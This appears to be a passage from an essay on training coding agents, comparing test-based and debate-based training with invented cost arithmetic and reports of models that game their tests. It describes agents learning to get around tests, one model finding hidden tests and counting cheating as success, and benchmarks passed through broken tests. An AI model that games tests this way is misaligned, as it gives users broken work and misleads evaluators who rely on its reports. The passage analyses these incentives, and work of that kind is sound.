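Suppose the agent trained on tests gets 80 of every 100 billing changes right, and an agent trained by debate gets 74 right. The test-trained agent has learned to get around its tests, so 10 of its bad changes go unnoticed, compared with 3 of the other agent's. Engineers discard the remaining bad changes. If a good change is worth 1 and an unnoticed fault costs L, the two agents are worth

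80 − 10L and 74 − 3L.

The debate-trained agent is the better choice if L is more than 6/7 (about 0.86). An unnoticed billing fault could easily cost more than one good change is worth. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that debate-trained agents leave fewer hidden faults. The debate experiments on mathematics measured accuracy, and the critics in them often reported faults that weren't there.

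GPT-5.6 Sol shows the difference between raw and usable capability in a real system. Counting its successful cheating as success rather than failure would make its time horizon more than 20 times as long. But a customer who asks for a working feature gains nothing from a program that finds the hidden tests. When cheating counts as failure, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

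The argument is much weaker where people can check results easily. Suppose an automatic comparison of every bill with the customer's contract catches nine tenths of the faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. The debate-trained agent is then worth 74 − 0.3L and the other agent 80 − L, so a fault would have to outweigh more than 8.6 good changes before the debate-trained agent was the better choice. The same comparison would also be a better training reward. A rival who uses it gets the more accurate agent and avoids most of the hidden faults.

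Training on checked answers may also have an advantage beyond tasks whose answers can be checked. Rahman and colleagues trained a Qwen model specialised in mathematics on eight graph puzzles, and its score on a separate set of mathematics problems rose by 21 points. Such gains may partly reflect abilities the model already had, and Llama models usually showed less transfer. Still, a developer who refused to train on checked answers would give up an easy source of improvement, and Leike thought that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

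Competition also favours whatever customers can measure, which can push developers towards cheap tests where tests exist. Until somebody audited SWE-bench Pro, a model that passed a broken test looked just as good as one that had written the feature properly. Where there are no tests, competition can push developers towards cheap judges. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

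Customers and evaluators can change these incentives by refusing to count cheating as success, as METR normally does, but only when they can detect the cheating. No developer has a reliable checker to train on for research plans or readable code, so a developer with a better judge could gain an advantage in capability as well as safety.
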